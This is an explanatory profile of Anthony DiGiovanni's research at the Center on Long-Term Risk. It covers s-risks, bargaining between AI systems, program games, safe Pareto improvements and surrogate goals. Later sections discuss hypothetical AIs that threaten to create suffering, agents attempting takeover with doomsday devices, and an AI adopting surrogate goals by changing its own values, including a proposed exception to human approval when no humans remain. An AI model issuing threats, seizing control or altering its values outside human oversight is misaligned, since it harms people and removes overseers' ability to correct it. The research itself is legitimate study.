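# Anthony DiGiovanni: career and research at the Center on Long-Term Risk

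## From statistics at Michigan to the Center on Long-Term Risk

Anthony DiGiovanni studies how advanced AI systems might bargain with each other and how that bargaining could go badly wrong. He works at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity registered in England and Wales that tries to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In November 2026, CLR's *Team* page listed him as Research Lead, in charge of the agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were, and sometimes leave some better off. He has a master's degree in statistics from the University of Michigan and first came to CLR as a summer research fellow in 2020.

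### CLR and s-risks

According to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took its present name in 2020, when it brought together work that the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute had been doing separately. That work concerned s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. CLR then had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff, based in London.

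DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which CLR published in 2023, sorts these risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other goal, as when a civilisation runs detailed simulations of evolution and ignores what the simulated animals feel. In agential s-risks, someone with great power causes suffering on purpose, for instance out of malice or revenge. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes. Wild animals suffer this way on Earth, and a future civilisation might do nothing about similar suffering. His closest historical comparison is factory farming. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards and about 70 billion a year by 2020, and few people involved wanted the animals to suffer.

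AI matters here because it could give a few agents, or a few sets of goals, control over resources far beyond anything on Earth today, and could make those goals very hard to change later. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is particularly worried about conflict between AI systems. A 2024 agenda by Mia Taylor focused on the deliberate creation of suffering during such conflicts, though CLR's *Research* page now marks the agenda as superseded.

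The mechanism is a threat between two AI systems that want incompatible things. If one knows that the other cares about the welfare of sentient beings, it can threaten to create suffering unless it gets its way. If the target believes the threat and gives in, the threat isn't carried out. If the target thinks it is a bluff, or has already committed to never giving in, the threatener may go through with it. This can happen even if neither system values suffering for its own sake. Building an AI that faithfully serves humane people isn't enough to prevent it, since an opponent can threaten what those people care about. Both sides would usually have preferred some agreement to the fight, so researchers are trying to understand why capable agents would fail to reach one.

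### Learning to play against an opponent that changes

DiGiovanni's published work at Michigan dealt with a related but more tractable problem: how a learning system should act when another agent keeps changing its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Ambuj Tewari, of Michigan's statistics department, presented an algorithm for it in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* at the 2021 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Tewari proposed the problem, and DiGiovanni wrote the paper and the code with a grant from CLR's fund.

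Their setting is a Markov game, in which two players repeatedly choose actions that together determine the rewards and the next state. The game is general-sum, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Player 2 follows one fixed policy for a while, then switches to another, using *k* policies over *T* time steps. Player 1 knows the rules of the game and the general family that the policies come from, but not the parameters that define each policy or when the switches happen.

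As long as player 2 sticks to one policy, player 1 faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, because a fixed opponent is part of the environment. Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, handles this case. Player 1 keeps a probability distribution over the opponent's parameters, draws one set at random, and plays the best response to it for a stretch of time called an epoch. Player 1 then updates the distribution based on what the opponent did and draws again. The draws vary widely at first, which makes player 1 explore, and later cluster around the true parameters.

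This fails when player 2 switches policies, because the accumulated data describe the old policy. DiGiovanni and Tewari added a test at the start of each epoch. The algorithm tabulates how often player 2 took each action in each state in each of the last two epochs. If the two tables differ by more than a set threshold, the algorithm discards what it has learned and returns to its initial distribution.

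The measure of success is regret, the gap between player 1's total reward and what an oracle would have earned on average by knowing every policy and every switch time in advance:

regret = Σ (length of phase × best long-run average reward in that phase) − total reward received

DiGiovanni and Tewari proved that expected regret, even for the worst choice of policies and switch times their assumptions allow, grows no faster than

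*k* + √(*kT* log(*T* log *T*)),

up to a constant factor. No algorithm can beat √(*kT*) in general, so the result is optimal apart from the logarithm. An older method that resets on a fixed timetable has a bound that grows as *k*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3). With six policies and 100,000 steps, √(*kT*) is about 775 and the older rate about 3,900, although both figures leave out constants that could change the comparison.

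The proof bounds the probability that the test fails. With a well-chosen threshold, the chance of a false alarm in any phase is at most 1/√(*kT*), and so is the chance of missing a real switch for two epochs in a row. A failure can reduce reward by at most about *T*, and there are *k* phases, so failures add regret on the order of *k* × *T*/√(*kT*), which equals √(*kT*). The rest of the regret is what Thompson sampling would have incurred if the switch times were known.

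The proof relies heavily on two assumptions, that each policy lasts long enough for player 1 to learn it and that the game keeps returning to a particular starting state. DiGiovanni and Tewari dropped the second assumption in their experiments because none of the test games had a state that clearly qualified. They ran 100,000-step games with six phases, drew ten random switching schedules per game, averaged 30 runs on each schedule and reported the worst average. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the new algorithm's regret grew roughly with the square root of time, while plain Thompson sampling and a version with scheduled resets did far worse. In a grid world where two players race for a single goal square, the new algorithm had less than half the regret of those two. The results were weaker in Bach-or-Stravinsky, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different meeting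 point. Regret in that game looked closer to linear, though it was still below that of the two baselines. A variant that compared estimated parameters instead of raw action counts did better there, but no proof supports it.

The guarantee is also of little use against a strategic opponent. The oracle in the definition faces the same sequence of policies that player 1 faced, but a strategic player 2 might have behaved quite differently towards a better player 1. DiGiovanni and Tewari left open the problem of achieving low regret against adaptive opponents. In DiGiovanni's later papers with CLR colleagues, the agents can read each other's code, so they do not have to guess each other's strategies from past moves.

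### Suffering-focused ethics and the case against prioritising extinction

His interest in AI risk began before the Michigan paper. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, DiGiovanni recalled mentioning *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and the research paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in his personal statement for graduate school. His profile there describes him as a "suffering-focused AI safety researcher". Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which preventing suffering, or at least intense suffering, matters more than creating happiness or other goods.

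Several themes of DiGiovanni's later work already appear in his early comments on the forum, at least one of which he wrote before graduate school. He told another user that the most plausible s-risks anyone could foresee in some detail seemed to him to be AI alignment problems, meaning failures to make AI systems do what people intend. Elsewhere he pointed to the "very repugnant conclusion" as an important objection to classical utilitarianism.

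That objection became the core of a long essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists among the 2021 output of its fellows and grantees. The essay replies to "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive", by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. They argued, roughly, that if humanity survives, its descendants will probably have values that people today would endorse on reflection, and the technology to act on them. They concluded that preventing extinction is good in expectation, perhaps even for someone who cares mostly about suffering. DiGiovanni answered that this conclusion is not robust, and that people who care about the long-term future have better options, including s-risk reduction.

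He began with ethics. On one view, the value of a world is its total happiness minus its total suffering, with the two weighed symmetrically. This implies that a world in which everyone is very happy and nobody suffers is worse than one with a larger population whose lives are nothing but agony, as long as the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the very repugnant conclusion, and DiGiovanni took it as a reason to give up the symmetry. Counting suffering as, say, ten times as important as happiness does not help, because ten times as many barely good lives bring the conclusion back. The conclusion does not follow if no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently extreme suffering.

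On such a view, a mostly happy future may still be bad, since a very large future would probably contain a great many miserable lives. DiGiovanni then added arguments about what that future would contain. One is aimed at readers who think that value is complex, meaning that a good world needs many things to go right together. Suffering doesn't seem to need many things to coincide, so futures that fall short of the ideal could easily contain much that is bad and little that is good.

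In another argument, about wild animals, he supposed a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, real or simulated, on the scale of a million Earth-sized planets. The expected result is one additional Earth's worth of wildlife. Even a very small probability can therefore be enough to justify the worry, but he assumed this one as a conservative figure and did not derive it.

The strongest consideration on the other side is that non-humans might settle space if humans die out. DiGiovanni argued that someone who thinks human colonisation is bad should still want to prevent extinction only if *p* × *x* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that non-humans colonise space after human extinction and *x* is how many times as bad their colonisation would be as ours. With Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own guess of 30 per cent for *p*, non-human colonisation would have to be more than three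 times as bad. He saw no good evidence for that, but admitted that he too could only guess.

None of this led him to favour extinction. He argued against any attempt to raise the risk of it, because doing so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values and possibly cause other catastrophes.

The sharpest reply in the comments challenged a supporting premise. DiGiovanni had cited Arrhenius's theorem that five attractive principles of population ethics cannot all be true, and had concluded that both symmetric and suffering-focused views must accept something implausible. A commenter pointed out that the theorem assumes a wonderful life can be turned into a terrible one in a finite number of slight steps. Without that assumption, all five principles can be true together, provided that some goods outrank others absolutely. Someone could then hold that no number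 of barely good lives makes up for agony but that enough wonderful lives do, in which case a large, mostly happy future might make up for the suffering in it.

DiGiovanni gives a partial answer in his essay, where he points out that the compensating lives could each combine intense happiness with almost as much intense suffering. Replacing a world without suffering with a world of agony plus many such lives still seems to him a poor trade. He concedes that this version should be less troubling to people who were bothered by how drab the barely good lives were. The disagreement is therefore about whether great happiness for some people can ever compensate for extreme suffering in others, which the theorem does not settle.

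He gave his own reasons for saying no in a later exchange on the forum. Someone had argued that happy people are grateful to exist, and that their gratitude should count in favour of creating them. DiGiovanni replied that gratitude is evidence of a benefit only compared with the alternative, in which nobody feels deprived. Critics will say this assumes what it needs to prove, that a good must relieve some lack to count. DiGiovanni also objected to filing s-risks under "existential risks", because people may use the broad label to win support and then discuss only extinction and the loss of human control.

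In the 2023 guide, DiGiovanni made a case that depends less on sharing his ethics. He pointed out that moral views differ on what makes a future good, but severe suffering is bad on nearly all of them, so someone unsure which view is right still has a reason to work on s-risks. He also gave the opposing argument that preventing extinction keeps options open, since a surviving humanity could work out its priorities later. He responded that settlers scattered across astronomical distances may be unable to coordinate, and that an AI that had taken control from humans could also cause an s-risk. He granted that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which weakens the case for anyone who expects the future to be very good. He also assumed, with some hedging, that people today can predictably influence the far future, a premise he has since examined much more critically.

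By the time the guide came out, he was on CLR's staff. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists him in the Causes of Conflict group under Jesse Clifton. The group was doing most of the organisation's work on AI conflict, and he is an author of all four publications the review selected from the group's work that year. Neither CLR's annual reviews for 2021 and 2022 nor its staff page gives the date he joined or his first degree.

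## Work with Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé on bargaining between AI systems

DiGiovanni wrote his main papers on bargaining with two colleagues from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Jesse Clifton, who led the Causes of Conflict group, was a CLR trustee by November 2026, according to the organization. Nicolas Macé came as a summer research fellow in 2021, a year after DiGiovanni, and gave CLR as his affiliation on the paper that the three presented in 2025. They wanted to know whether AI systems that can inspect each other's code could avoid the damaging fights that people and states get into.

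### Why capable agents might still fight

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war despite the losses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts from two of his answers. One is private information. A state knows its own military strength better than its enemy does and has a reason to exaggerate it, so the enemy can't take its word. The other is that neither side can credibly promise to keep a peaceful bargain.

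AI systems might do better than states on both counts, since they could open their internal workings to each other and make commitments that others can verify. But the ability to commit is also dangerous. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some contested resource. Because verification takes time, both may lock in their demands before seeing the other's, and the demands add up to 120 per cent. Each AI could instead promise to back down if the other had made a clashing commitment, but that promise would invite the other to demand more, so both may decide not to make it.

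Clifton, DiGiovanni and a colleague wrote a series of posts in 2022 on conflict between artificial general intelligences, asking when work specifically to prevent it would add anything to ordinary alignment work. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022), DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argued that evolution can favour agents that care directly about whether others do well or badly, when complicated strategies are penalised and a simple one has to serve in many different situations. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), the same three considered how an AI might come to want to harm others and what developers could do about it.

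The two papers on bargaining use program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before acting. The standard example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's program would then defect too.

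### Disclosing a secret only to a committed counterpart

Earlier research on program games had mostly left out private information. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player has a "type", which covers whatever only that player knows. Each player submits a device that determines the player's action and which of the other players learn its type. Both can depend on the other players' devices. A player can keep its type secret but can't misrepresent it.

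The players' devices are meant to carry out a joint plan that specifies what everyone does for each combination of types. If every player submits the device the plan calls for, the devices disclose their owners' types to each other and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the other devices share their owners' types with each other but not with the deviator, and act to minimize the deviator's payoff.

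DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem, the game theorists' term for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. In their games, a set of payoffs can occur in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces it.
- It is interim individually rational. For each player, the others have a punishment so severe that the player, whatever its type, expects at least as much from the plan as from its best response to the punishment.

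Every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse, is therefore attainable if it satisfies the second condition. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that no player could gain by lying about its type. Verified disclosure removes that requirement, which matters because in some bargaining problems no efficient outcome meets it. However, the new theorem assumes that players submit their devices simultaneously and independently, share a trustworthy random signal, and start from the same probabilities for everyone's types.

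*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the paper, describes a case where the ability to disclose information is not enough unless conditions can be attached. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and the country also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would profit from a sneak attack on the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also learn where the weak point is.

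Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, that war costs each side 0.1, and that country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Using the formula in the workshop paper, country 1 makes a low offer whenever it puts the chance of a strong army below

(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2/3.

The low offer is 0.2, which is what a weak country 2 would expect from war after subtracting the costs of fighting. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war, so it refuses the offer and fights. Admitting inspectors wouldn't help it, because country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.6, which a strong country 2 already expects from war, and then attack the weak point.

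Country 2 can commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would have got from war. Against a weak country 2, country 1 keeps 0.7 instead of the 0.8 its low offer would have left it. With these numbers, country 1 gains from this arrangement only if it thinks a strong army is more likely than a weak one. It would do better under other peaceful splits, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose.

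The example also depends on country 2 being unable to show its strength without exposing the weak point. If it could, a strong country 2 would do so, and country 1 would conclude from silence that the army was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could face the same problem, because sharing source code or a neural network's parameters may reveal exploitable details along with the relevant ones.

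The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices they were designed for. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that responds to how other programs behave, building on work by Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who had worked at CLR. With a small probability ε, the program discloses and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other programs and responds to what they would do. The unconditional part keeps the programs from simulating each other forever, but it also lets cheating occasionally succeed. The most that anyone can gain by cheating is (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 1 per cent.

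DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no AI system or human institution at the time was as transparent or as able to make binding commitments as their model assumes. An AI would have to prove that the code it shared controlled its behaviour, and a counterpart reading that code might learn information the AI wanted to keep private as well as its strategy. They suggested that AIs could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the devices allowed.

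### Bargaining as before, with a cheaper way to fail

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé addressed the problem that two sides can want different deals even when they have no secrets from each other. They first circulated the paper in 2024 and presented it the next year at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

Their running example has two AI assistants arranging a meeting for the people they represent. The first person values a meeting in slot 1 at 3 and in slot 2 or 3 at 1. The second values slot 2 at 3 and the other slots at 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that asks for its own favourite slot but concedes to any program that always insists on a different one. The best response is then a program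 that always insists on one's own favourite. If both sides reason this way, they both get 0. The paper calls this a subjective equilibrium, since each strategy maximises expected payoff given beliefs that may be wrong. Much of the earlier literature studied Nash equilibria, where each strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, and so did not address this kind of failure.

The proposed remedy goes back to unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, where Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. These goals are meant to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about. He later developed a more general and formal version with Vincent Conitzer, called safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In their framework, people delegate a game to representatives without assigning probabilities to how the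 representatives will play it. They look for new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off however the representatives play. For example, two parties heading for war over a territory might tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each party having the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues defined SPIs for program games. Let **p** be the pair of programs that the players would originally have used, and let *U*ᵢ(**p**) be player *i*'s payoff from it. A transformation *f*, which replaces each player's program with another, is an SPI if

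*U*ᵢ(*f*(**p**)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(**p**) for every player *i* and every pair **p**,

and if the inequality is strict for at least one player and one pair. The word "safe" refers to the condition that this holds for every pair. Nobody has to know in advance how the bargaining would have gone.

They built such a transformation out of renegotiation. A renegotiation program contains the player's original program as its default, plus a rule that assigns a proposed improvement to bad outcomes. It runs as follows:

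1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It compares its own proposed improvement on that outcome with the other program's proposal.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI and will each try to take over if they can't agree. A's original program demands a 50 per cent share of those values no matter what. B's demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device. The renegotiating versions of the programs make the same demands, but if the other side refuses, each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without any doomsday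 device. The proposals match, so the agents fight for control in this less destructive way. Neither side has lowered its demand, and B's original threat still stands against any opponent that doesn't renegotiate.

### When each side would choose to renegotiate

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone adopts it. But that doesn't give each player a reason to adopt it, because a player might fear that being willing to renegotiate would weaken its bargaining position. The 2025 paper is mostly about finding beliefs that rule out this fear.

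The basic assumption is that others won't punish renegotiation. If two programs don't renegotiate, each player must be certain that the other's program responds to their renegotiation program exactly as it would have responded to the default program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because the renegotiation program then also responds to the other program just as its default would. They also assume that players renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way.

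Their first result is that adding renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff, whatever its original program was. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something else, the player gets what it would have got anyway. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well as before.

The proposals may well differ, though. In the territorial dispute, one party might accept only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer had called this the SPI selection problem, and it could bring back the disagreement that SPIs are meant to make less harmful. DiGiovanni and his co-authors responded with a second algorithm, in which each program specifies a set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

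DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that the players have no reason to prefer one such rule to another, because a player can compensate for an unfavorable rule by announcing a different set. The players still have to settle on a rule, much as drivers have to settle on a side of the road.

A player also needs different sets for different opponents. Accepting a modest compromise helps against a stubborn opponent, but against a more generous one, the rule might pick that compromise over a better outcome. The second algorithm therefore lets each player's set depend on the other player's program.

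The Pareto meet minimum, a term from the economist Matthew Rabin, is the pair of payoffs made up of the lowest that each player gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each person, the same as meeting in slot 3. The second result is that, under suitable beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least to these payoffs, so both are guaranteed at least that much.

In the argument, each player adds outcomes to its set that give it at least its floor and raise the other side's payoff only as far as the other side's floor. Because of that limit, the other side seems to have no reason to bargain harder in response, and the theorem assumes that players are certain it won't. The theorem also assumes that adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never leads the selection rule to pick something worse for anyone. Each player then loses nothing by making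 the additions. Once both have made them, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each at least its floor.

The value of this guarantee depends on what the players are fighting over. If they are dividing something and every possible split is efficient, a player's worst efficient outcome is the one in which the other side takes everything. The guarantee then ensures only that no player ends up worse off than by giving in completely. That is weak protection in an ordinary negotiation, but it would still rule out the worst wars. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a July 2024 summary by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation.

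The third result is that no better guarantee is possible under the same assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that players can end up close to the floor even if they renegotiate over many rounds, with a strict improvement in each. Suppose each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round. Each player's best plan is then to make tiny concessions and wait. If both do this, they improve in every round but can still finish arbitrarily close to the floor.

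### Objections to the result

Oesterheld has pointed out what he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. Showing that new instructions beat a particular default doesn't show that they beat every alternative. In his framework with Conitzer, the default is that the representatives play the real game, and an SPI has them play a modified game that is better for everyone. Some third game might be better still for one of the players, so it is unclear why that player should settle for the SPI. DiGiovanni responds by looking for transformations that improve on any program, as the 2025 paper aims to do. A player who has thought of a cleverer strategy can make it the default and add renegotiation to it. This removes the special status of the default, but whether players would choose to renegotiate still depends on what they believe about each other.

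Macé and colleagues called the assumptions about those beliefs mild in 2024, but DiGiovanni now lists them among the things that need more work, along with the assumptions that agents commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. He reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument didn't seem to need simultaneous commitment, but he wants to check this more precisely. He also credits James Faville and Lukas Finnveden with the objection that agents may deliberately ignore the details of each other's programs for fear of being exploited. An agent might then respond to a coarse feature, such as whether its opponent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against opponents that do.

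Finnveden's other objection is to the second algorithm itself. A program with the extra outcomes adjusts them to its opponent, but it offers them to every opponent that uses the same kind of algorithm, including one that has become more aggressive because of the offer. In the meeting example, suppose the second assistant would otherwise have agreed to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each person on average. If the first assistant's program always accepts slot 3 as a fallback, the second can hold out for slot 2, which is worth 3 to its own side. If that fails, its side gets 1 instead of 0. The fallback makes holding out less risky, so the first person may end up with 1 instead of 2.

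The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the objection makes it much harder to believe the assumption that nobody would bargain harder in response to the offer. DiGiovanni accepts that the algorithm needs reworking and proposes offering the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder against players that use SPIs. An opponent who did so would lose the fallback, and with it the reason to be aggressive. The change looks straightforward to him, but he has not yet confirmed formally that it works.

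## His present work: keeping safe Pareto improvements possible

DiGiovanni posted *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 April 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that most of its current work falls under this agenda and another on the personas that language models take on.

SPIs are meant to leave everyone better off, and DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use them by default. But he doesn't find this overwhelmingly likely, because early AIs or the people overseeing them could close off the option by mistake. He is also unsure whether general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Because the conflicts that SPIs could prevent are so large, he thinks it is worthwhile to make their use even modestly more likely.

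SPIs might also come too late, after a conflict has broken out. DiGiovanni emphasizes this risk less because developers are more likely to agree to keep an option open than to prioritize using it.

### How a surrogate goal draws off a threat

Much of the agenda concerns surrogate goals, an idea Oesterheld proposed in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

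Suppose that A is an AI that cares about preventing suffering, and B wants a concession from it. B could threaten to create suffering unless A gives in. A can prepare for this as follows:

1. A picks an outcome that does no damage to anything it originally cared about, say the manufacture of some useless object.
2. A changes its own values, or designs a successor, so that it dislikes this outcome for its own sake.
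3. A shows B that it will now give in to threats of making the object as readily as it would have given in to threats of suffering.
4. B threatens to make the object. If A refuses and B goes through with it, B has wasted some resources, but A's original goal is unharmed.

In the last step, B has to choose the new target. If both threats worked equally well and B would lose the same amount by carrying out either one, B would have no reason to switch. A therefore makes the surrogate threat slightly less harmful to B. In DiGiovanni's formulation, A is just as likely to concede to a surrogate threat that B would lose *x* by carrying out as to an ordinary threat that B would lose *x* + ε by carrying out, where ε is very small.

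Suppose the concession is worth 10 to B and A gives in 60 per cent of the time. If B loses 5.1 by carrying out the ordinary threat, B expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5.1 = 3.96 from making it. If B loses 5 by carrying out the surrogate threat, B expects 4. B therefore slightly prefers the surrogate threat, and A concedes exactly as often as before. The smaller loss might lead B to demand more, but only in proportion to the tiny difference.

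If B doubts that A cares about the useless object, threatening it is a risk for B, and A may need to offer a bigger discount to compensate. DiGiovanni, who developed this account with Mia Taylor, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Julian Stastny and Jesse Clifton, adds that A needs only a credible policy of responding to surrogate threats in this way, not a broad change in its preferences.

### Two ways to lose the option

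DiGiovanni uses surrogate goals to illustrate what he calls implementation lock-out, where an early decision leaves later AIs unable to use an SPI at all. He imagines developers who have never thought much about surrogate goals and who, to keep their AI's values from drifting, strictly prohibit it from changing them without human approval. Adopting a surrogate goal is a change of values, so it requires that approval. If a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve the change, and the surviving AI can't use a surrogate goal to deflect later threats from its original goal.

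The developers could have added an exception for surrogate goals that applies only when the AI can't reach any humans. DiGiovanni thinks this would carry minimal risk of misalignment, but he doesn't explain how the developers would ensure that the AI applied the exception correctly. The AI would have to judge whether a change in its values really was a surrogate goal and whether there was nobody to ask, and a mistake about either could defeat the purpose of the original rule.

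Incentive lock-out can happen even when every AI involved is able to use an SPI, because each one also needs an incentive to use it, and an early decision may remove that incentive. If SPIs turn out to be harder to agree on after one side has already committed itself, developers could lose the option by waiting too long.

The order of commitments may matter especially for surrogate goals, since Oesterheld has argued that an agent should adopt one before it decides on other commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal will not want threats against that goal carried out, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. Its predecessor loses nothing if those threats are carried out, so if it sets the demands first, it can make them recklessly. A counterpart that notices this may refuse to redirect its threats toward the surrogate goal.

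Surrogate goals might avoid a difficulty with renegotiation. A counterpart that renegotiates needs to know how the other side's program would have behaved if it had refused, which could be very hard to verify. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether it would be enough to give an AI a surrogate goal and delegate all the bargaining to it. The counterpart would then only have to verify the change of goal.

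### Demands that rise because failure is cheaper

An SPI can leave each side's demands unchanged and still encourage higher demands beforehand. An AI that expects an SPI to soften any conflict may start by asking for more, just as someone with good fire insurance may be less careful with candles. Its counterpart can foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni has two candidate conditions that would reassure the counterpart.

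Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Agreeing to an SPI with such an agent leaves the counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would. Foreknowledge independence means that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known before setting them that the counterpart would not take part.

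An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent of some resource whether or not its counterpart participates. This satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known in advance that the counterpart would not participate, it violates foreknowledge independence, because the prospect of an SPI has raised its demand by 10 percentage points. If it meets a counterpart that refuses SPIs and insists on 50 per cent, their demands add up to 110 per cent and they end up in a conflict with no SPI to soften it. Without the prospect of an SPI, they would have split the resource evenly.

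In the agenda's formal version, *p*ᵢ is the original program to which agent *i* applies the SPI. Both conditions require the SPI not to change the program's demands. Participation independence also requires *p*ᵢ to be the program *i* would have chosen if the other agents had *used* their original programs. Foreknowledge independence instead requires it to be the program *i* would have chosen if it had *believed* they would use them. In the 2025 paper with Clifton and Macé, the agents choose their programs independently of each other, so participation independence holds automatically. DiGiovanni calls these working definitions and isn't sure he will keep them.

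He also finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers in the area think it important. The condition protects against backfiring. If developers give an AI an SPI and other AIs turn out not to use them, the AI still bargains as it would have anyway. But the condition could also constrain decisions made much earlier in AI development. Oesterheld has worried about a person who plans to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in twenty years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan. Satisfying the condition might mean leaving a series of bargaining decisions to later AIs, so DiGiovanni wants to know whether the condition is necessary before anyone asks developers to meet it.

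### Testing models, persuading developers and using AI assistants

The agenda has three workstreams. In the first, DiGiovanni and his colleagues look for clear mistakes by current AI models. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment that would rule out an SPI, or fail to suggest an SPI where one would obviously help. It might misunderstand the concept even when given a definition, or treat a question that experts still dispute as settled. It might also fail to look into such options before a high-stakes decision, despite having the time and tools to do so. They plan to start with ordinary chats, move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and later use richer simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy. They also want to see whether models do better when given explanatory material about SPIs.

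This work is at an early stage. The agenda links to one preliminary example and gives no failure rates. In a follow-up guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni describes a starting workflow, his rough sense of what counts as an unambiguous failure, and next steps that build on what he has tried so far. He keeps the code in a private repository and offers access to collaborators.

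DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he doesn't know how well findings about current models will apply to future ones. He also warns that a correction could do harm, since a model trained to be wary of commitments might delay one that would have made an SPI possible. This is one reason he focuses on narrow errors and doesn't try to change a model's general bargaining style.

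A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum where DiGiovanni also posted the agenda, asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves and what tests of today's systems could reveal about future ones. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and that he saw no reason the method would work less well for this problem. His reply defends the method in general, but the tests will be of little use if future AIs bargain in ways that can't be predicted from current models. He also said he had written the agenda for people who already share CLR's priorities and didn't expect it to persuade others on its own.

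The second workstream is conceptual. Besides studying the incentives to use SPIs, DiGiovanni plans to collect scenarios in which someone accidentally rules them out. Ideally, he would turn these into a checklist for developers and AIs. He might drop the checklist if most of the danger comes from AIs racing to commit before their rivals do, since a list of risk factors wouldn't stop such a race. The checklist would be unnecessary if making people and AIs aware of SPIs prevented most mistakes, since companies could then just include good material about SPIs in training data.

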